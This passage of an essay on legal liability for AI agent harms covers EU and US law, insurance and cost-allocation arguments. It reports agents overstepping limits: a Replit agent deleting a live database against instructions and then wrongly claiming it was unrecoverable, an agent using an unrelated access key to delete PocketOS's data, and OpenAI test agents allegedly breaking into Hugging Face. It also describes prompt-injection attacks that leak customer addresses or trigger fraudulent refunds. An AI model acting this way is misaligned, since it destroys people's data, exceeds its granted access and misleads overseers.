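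People can rely fully on these rules only once their country has put them into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in August that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished doing so, twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps and five had made no known public progress. A directive does not itself bind private companies, so in a country that misses the deadline, an injured person would depend on how far judges could interpret existing national law to fit the directive.

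Countries may not weaken Article 15, but they can differ on some other points. Finland will hold manufacturers liable even for defects that nobody could have discovered. Finland and Sweden have also proposed wording that could make it easier for claimants to rely on the presumptions, and courts may have to decide whether the directive permits this.

### How a user's acceptance can still count

Although Article 15 prevents a user from signing away a claim, the user's acceptance can affect the claim in two other ways.

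The first is through the definition of a defect. Because courts consider how a company presents its product, a provider can argue that nobody was entitled to expect complete protection from prompt injection after reading a warning like Microsoft's. If courts accepted this too readily, providers could use warnings to limit their liability, much as Article 15 forbids them to do by contract. But courts must also consider foreseeable use, and it is easy to foresee that people will enable an agent without knowing how to recognise a hostile document.

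The user's own fault can also reduce or even eliminate compensation. If an agent destroys a user's data worth €10,000 and a court finds the user 30% to blame for approving the deletion, the provider would pay €7,000.

€10,000 × (1 − 30%) = €7,000

A provider that relied on this would have to explain why the approval was careless. That would be hard if the prompt showed only an obscure command, since even Anthropic's professional testers approved most of the clearly dangerous commands they saw.

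The EU's 1993 directive on unfair contract terms gives consumers further protection that extends beyond injury, property and data. A standard term that the consumer had no chance to negotiate is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance in the parties' rights to the consumer's detriment. An unfair term does not bind the consumer. The directive's list of terms that may be unfair includes those that inappropriately limit a consumer's rights when the business performs the contract badly.

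A term that makes a consumer pay for a flight they asked an agent to book is probably fair, but it is much harder to defend one that makes them pay for flights an attacker ordered after the provider's own filter failed. Removing the term doesn't by itself entitle the consumer to any money, because they still need a legal ground for the claim, such as the provider's breach of contract.

### When a company blames the software

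*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is an early case on responsibility for a customer-service AI. Jake Moffatt needed a flight for a grandmother's funeral, and the airline's chatbot said that customers could buy a full-fare ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. Air Canada refused to pay the discount because its policy required customers to request it before travel.

Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and that Moffatt should have followed the chatbot's link to the correct policy. The British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected both arguments and ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars in damages and fees. It held that a company is responsible for the information on its website, whether from a chatbot or an ordinary page. The tribunal hears small claims and its decisions don't bind other courts, but the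 reasoning would apply easily to the retailer if its agent promised a refund the customer wasn't due.

California has since ruled out Air Canada's first argument by statute. AB 316, now section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing in their defence that it autonomously caused the alleged harm, as the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) explains. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no example of a defendant succeeding with this defence, so the law is mainly preventive.

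The industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce objected that courts might read the bill as excluding any evidence about how an AI system had behaved. The enacted text, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, largely addresses this objection by allowing defendants to present evidence about causation, whether they could have foreseen the harm, and the fault of others.

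Under AB 316, the victim still has to prove every element of the claim, so providers don't have to pay for everything their agents do. The law also applies to anyone who "used" the AI, so a consumer whose agent harms a stranger can't blame the agent either. A provider can still argue that someone else was at fault, for example that the user should have refused the action.

The leading US ruling on agents also treats the user as the one acting. Amazon had used federal and Californian laws against unauthorised computer access to obtain a court order keeping the AI company Perplexity's shopping assistant off its website. On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the order. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the court's reasoning that the assistant is "a tool, not a person", so it was the user who accessed Amazon's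 computers. *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (MediaPost, 2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place in September.

In *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Cooley expects the decision to give developers some protection. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks in comments on McCarthy's article where the decision leaves users. The judges did not want to expose ordinary users to criminal liability, but they noted that Amazon can still set terms for its customers. Presumably, Amazon could enforce those terms against someone whose agent breaks them. The judges expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, which includes negligence. Their ruling therefore doesn't decide who pays when an attacker manipulates an honest user's agent.

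US regulators and politicians seem unwilling to let companies blame their agents. Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson has refused to treat agents as independent actors, according to Brinsa's *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (2026). Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties want users as well as makers of advanced AI to face civil and criminal liability for its misuse.

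### Where the loss stays with the user

The EU directive's most important gap for consumers is lost money. JPMorgan Chase warned in October 2026 that customers who give an agent their login details will bear any resulting losses, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). The directive would not help these customers recover the money from the agent's provider, so they would need another claim, for instance under their contract or national negligence law.

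*'You don't want rogue agents'* (Hong, 2026) reports that the bank has also started blocking outside agents that log in with customers' details. It prefers data sharing that the customer has authorised through approved services. The German company Scalable Capital lets people place trades through AI assistants, but the user has to approve each trade and the assistant can't make payments or withdraw money. These controls limit the loss that the company or its users might have to bear.

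Business customers depend mainly on their contracts, which often cap the supplier's liability at the previous year's fees. If the retailer pays the software firm $500 a month under such a cap, it can recover at most $6,000. If fraud reached the daily ceiling every day for a month, the retailer would bear $24,000 of the $30,000 loss, even if the firm's filter was plainly at fault.

$30,000 − 12 × $500 = $24,000

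A head of operations who signs for the refund risk should therefore read the cap first. In some countries, including Germany, courts can strike out unfair standard terms between businesses. But a retailer would be unwise to count on this when it could negotiate a higher cap or keep the daily ceiling low.

Users of free tools may have nobody to claim compensation from. The EU directive excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. If an agent written by volunteers deletes a user's photographs, the volunteers are not liable under the directive. This exclusion is sensible, because volunteers who were liable for their mistakes to every user would stop publishing code. The exclusion does not cover a company that builds the same software into a product it sells.

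### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was trying out a coding agent from Replit. He had repeatedly told it not to change anything without permission, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then reported that nobody could restore the data, but Lemkin restored it.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised, promised a refund and announced that the company would separate test databases from live ones. A refund returns the price of the service, which may be much less than the value of the customer's lost time. Lemkin had agreed to use an experimental tool but had explicitly forbidden the action that caused the damage, so the deletion is hard to describe as a risk he had accepted. His written instructions had not prevented it, but Replit could prevent such accidents for every customer by separating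 the databases.

More parties shared responsibility in April 2026, when an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. According to Brinsa, the agent, a Cursor product running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, ran into a login problem while working in a test environment. It found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live data at PocketOS's cloud provider. The backups were stored nearby.

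PocketOS could have kept the key out of the agent's reach, Cursor could have made the agent ask before deleting anything, Anthropic could have trained the model to stop when it met a login problem, and the cloud provider could have delayed the deletion. Each can blame the other three. Even under the new EU directive, a company in PocketOS's position could not claim compensation, because it is a business. It would have to rely on its contracts with its suppliers. The car rental businesses that needed the data had no say in which agent PocketOS used or what it could reach.

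### Blame and the nearest human

When several companies could have prevented an accident, the person closest to it often gets the blame. The anthropologist M. C. Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator similarly absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it, despite having little control over what happened. Elish developed the idea from older accidents, including the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009.

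In 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The safety operator, who had been looking at a phone instead of watching the road, pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors had decided not to charge Uber, although federal investigators also criticised the company's safety culture. The operator was partly to blame, but Uber had designed a job in which someone had to watch a car drive itself for hours and react within seconds.

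The retailer would normally bear the loss from a fraudulent refund, but the support employee who approved it could lose a bonus or a job for missing something the filter had also missed.

Consumers can be blamed in the same way. A provider that asks the user to approve every action will have a long record of approvals, and both AB 316 and the EU directive let the provider argue that the user was partly at fault. Courts could discourage this by considering whether the user had a realistic chance of noticing the danger, as well as whether they approved the action.

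### Making the cheapest preventer pay

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for placing a loss on whoever can avoid it most cheaply, because that party then has a reason to prevent it whenever prevention costs less than the accident. This can reduce the total cost of accidents and precautions even when nobody has behaved badly.

Suppose the software firm can restrict its lookup tool once, for $50,000. Otherwise, each of its 200 retailers would have to spend $2,000 building its own check on outgoing replies.

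200 × $2,000 = $400,000

The firm can prevent the leaks for $50,000, an eighth of what they would cost, so it should bear the loss if they happen. If the law left the loss with the customers, who can't prevent the leaks, the firm would have little reason to spend the money.

The answer may be different for fraudulent refunds. The retailer's finance team already has the order histories and checks each day's payments, while the firm would have to hire people to do the same work remotely. The retailer can therefore probably prevent large losses at the lowest cost, and the firm can probably do the same for attacks that its filter should have caught. This supports dividing the loss, which a contract could do by making the firm repay fraud only when an already publicly known attack gets past its filter.

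After an accident, courts would often struggle to identify who could have prevented it at the lowest cost. In the PocketOS incident, for example, there were four candidates. A simple rule that usually places the loss on the right party can work better than a precise one that requires experts in every case. For design faults in a consumer agent, that party will usually be the provider, because it can fix the fault for all users.

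### The case against full provider liability

If providers had to pay for every loss, they would raise their prices and stop offering some useful agents. Higher prices could be unfair because users' expected losses can differ greatly. In the earlier example, two users have an agent with a 1 in 1,000 chance each month of deleting a folder. The user with a backup would lose one hour of work, and the other would lose 2,000 hours. At $20 an hour, their expected losses are $0.02 and $40 a month.

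1/1,000 × 1 × $20 = $0.02 a month

1/1,000 × 2,000 × $20 = $40 a month

If half the customers are of each kind and the provider charges everyone the same, it has to add about $20 a month. The careful user would pay $20 to insure against a loss of two cents. If careful users left over this, the average loss among those who stayed would rise, and so would the price. Full compensation would also give people less reason to keep backups.

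This objection is strong against making providers pay for every loss, including losses that users could easily prevent. It is weaker against liability for defects, because providers can often remove the cause. If the agent moved files to a recoverable folder instead of deleting them, the expected loss would fall to almost nothing for both users, and the extra $20 would fall too. A provider that must pay for deletions has a strong reason to add that folder. Users would also still have some reason to keep backups, because EU law reduces compensation for a user's own fault.

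Politicians disagree along similar lines. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of an effort to simplify EU law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026. Arba Kokalari of the centre-right replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. But the AI Act mainly sets duties for companies, and does not compensate a consumer whose agent has sent their savings to a fraudster.

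Weak liability can keep agents off the market too. JPMorgan has blocked outside agents at a time when customers would bear the losses, so leaving losses with users has not guaranteed them access to the agents they want.

### What insurers will cover

Insurance could reduce the conflict between compensation and price by spreading rare losses over many customers. But some insurers are excluding AI from ordinary business policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability cover, available from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for AI in policies that cover directors and professional services.

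One reason is that many customers can suffer the same loss at once. If attacks on the 200 retailers are unrelated, an insurer can expect claims of about $80,000 a month and plan for them. If one newly worded attack gets past the filter at every retailer, all 200 could lose $30,000 in the same month.

200 × $30,000 = $6,000,000

An insurer that had based its premiums on the usual losses would need enough money to cover a month with losses 75 times as large. A fire insurer can limit this problem by covering buildings in different cities, but retailers in different cities may all run the same model, so they could all have losses at the same time.

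Other insurers have begun to cover AI losses. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering cover through Lloyd's of London for losses when an AI tool performs much worse than it did at first. Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, combines insurance for agents with audits against its own safety standard. Doctronic has a malpractice policy in Utah. Few claims are public so far, so it is hard to tell what such policies pay for. If an insurer charged less for a restricted lookup tool than for open access, the retailer would have an immediate reason to choose the safer design.

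Reed Smith advises companies to check their product liability, cyber and professional policies against the EU directive's wider scope. The retailer should do this before it signs the acceptance record, because it may still bear a risk that its head of operations thinks it has passed to an insurer. Liability insurance normally pays an injured outsider only if the insured company owes them compensation.

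### People who agreed to nothing

In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents allegedly broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These were test agents, so no user had accepted the risk on anyone's behalf. PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026) notes that the hacked company pays for the cleanup in such a case, and reports that California's attorney general is suing OpenAI. A nonprofit has also sued, alleging that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control before the Hugging Face incident, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*.

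The new EU directive would help little in a similar case, because it compensates only individuals and exempts a manufacturer that has not yet placed its product on the market or put it into service. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes a growing debate over who is responsible for harm during testing, and the Green politician Kim van Sparrentak wants a liability law that covers testing and development.

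The retailer's customers are more exposed than Hugging Face, which has engineers and lawyers. Suppose the retailer connects the agent to its records, and an attacker sends an email that makes the agent reveal the names and addresses of 5,000 people. None of those people is bound by the head of operations' signature or the support employee's click.

If one of them is hiding from a violent former partner and is attacked as a result, the product liability directive could cover the injury. The software firm could not avoid liability by blaming the person who sent the email. But if the retailer had connected the records against the firm's instructions, the firm might argue that the retailer had substantially modified the product and should count as its manufacturer.

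The other customers have lost their privacy but have no injury or damaged property. In the EU, data protection law entitles them to compensation from an organisation whose breach of the rules causes them material or non-material damage. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023, in a case about hacked Bulgarian tax records, that fear of future misuse can count as damage. It also held that the organisation has to prove its security was appropriate, although a successful attack does not by itself prove that it was inadequate. Customers in the United States may find it harder to get compensation. California, for example, lets people claim fixed sums after some data breaches, but not when only their name and home address are exposed.

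Even a strong legal right to compensation may put little pressure on a retailer. Suppose 5,000 customers could each recover $200, but only 5% find out about their loss and make a claim. The retailer would pay $50,000 instead of $1 million.

5,000 × $200 = $1,000,000

5,000 × 5% × $200 = $50,000

The retailer would pay a twentieth of the compensation it owed, so even a company that expected to be held liable would spend too little on prevention. The customer in hiding would receive money only after the person they were hiding from had obtained their address.
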